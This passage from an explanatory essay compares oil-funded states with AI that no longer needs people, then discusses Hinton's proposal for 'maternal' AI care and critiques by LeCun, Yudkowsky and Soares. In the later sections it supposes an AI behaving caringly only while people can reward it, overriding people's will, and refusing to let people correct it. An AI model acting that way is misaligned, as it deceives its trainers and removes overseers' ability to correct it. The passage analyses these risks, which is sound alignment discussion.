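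The evidence from oil-funded states is mixed. In a 2001 study of 113 states between 1971 and 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for other differences. He found some evidence that governments with oil money can tax less and spend more, which weakens demands for a say in how they rule. He also found signs that these governments spend more on security forces.

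Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that countries with oil may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals didn't generally make them more authoritarian. In 2014 Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that the harmful effect appeared only from about the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil income that had largely gone to foreign companies. If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect depends on who receives the money, which would matter for AI too.

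Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and has remained one. Institutions built while a state needed its people can therefore survive after the state gains a large income that doesn't depend on those people. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians as officials, police and soldiers, and the governments of less democratic oil states need their people for the same jobs. AI that could do those jobs would remove more of the state's dependence on people than oil has.

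Kuwait gives its citizens free health care and charges them no income tax, although they have much less political power than Norwegians. This partly supports Barnett, since a rich state can keep people comfortable without needing much from them. But benefits that depend on a ruler's discretion are less secure than benefits people can defend by voting. Kuwait also relies on many foreign workers, who don't receive most of these benefits, so even being needed doesn't ensure that people are treated well.

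### A mother's care

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has proposed a kind of care that wouldn't depend on AI needing people. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that people won't be able to keep machines subservient once the machines are more intelligent than people. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that he wanted AI to treat people as a mother treats her child. He gave a baby and its mother as an example of a less intelligent being guiding a more intelligent one.

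Hinton later told a conference in Toronto that "we need to make them care more about us than they do about themselves", according to BetaKit. He thought only AI that cared in this way could protect people from other AI that had gone wrong, and he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far". He was still making the comparison in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reports his hope that such care would last even if AI could change its own programming.

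A baby needs its mother far more than she needs it, and she cares for it anyway. Care like hers could continue after AI no longer needed people, even though trade between them would end. But natural selection gave human mothers this care over many generations, and AI has no such history.

Nobody has a reliable method for giving AI this kind of care. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own proposal, in which AI could act only to achieve set goals within built-in limits. The Decoder reports that these limits included empathy and subservience, and simple rules such as not running people over. Testing whether a robot cares about people is much harder than testing whether it runs them over. Training can reward caring behaviour, but an AI might learn to behave that way only while people can reward it.

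Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raise a different difficulty in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their website If Anyone Builds It. They don't discuss Hinton there, but their argument applies to his proposal. They argue that AI's care for people can differ in more than amount, which is all that varies in Mohseni's model. An AI might care about something close to human welfare and still produce a terrible result.

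For example, an AI might grant everyone's wishes until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or change them to suit its tastes, much as people might rid nature of painful parasites if they could. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not forecasts. People who love pugs have similarly changed them to suit human tastes, and the dogs suffer as a result.

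*Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, also on If Anyone Builds It, considers the idea that AI might care for people as a child cares for its parents, which reverses the roles in Hinton's picture. Nearly all mammals and birds look after their young, but in only a few species do the young grow up to look after their parents. Hinton's version, with AI as the parent, at least starts from the more common kind of care. But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would produce the care its designers intended. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people mostly want things that used to go along with having descendants. An AI trained to love people might likewise come to want something that went along with loving them in training, such as keeping them alive, even against their will.

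Mohseni includes a mild form of this problem. Suppose an AI has an alignment of 0.97, but only half of its care follows people's real welfare, and the other half is for something its choices don't affect. It then behaves as if its alignment were 0.94, below the 0.97 needed when κ is 100. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a worse form, in which the misdirected part of an AI's care leads it to act against people's interests.

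Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest for an AI powerful enough to get exactly what it wants. Human mothers are often wrong about what is good for their children, but relatives and teachers can step in, and older children can object. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people might one day build an AI that wants to do what they really mean, though they don't think present training methods can achieve it. They consider it more important that an AI let people correct its mistakes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are, which would give the machines a reason to defer to people.

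This is hard to combine with the lasting care that Hinton wants. An AI that refused to let anyone weaken its care might keep caring about people after it stopped needing them. But if it was wrong about what was good for them, it might also refuse to let them correct it.
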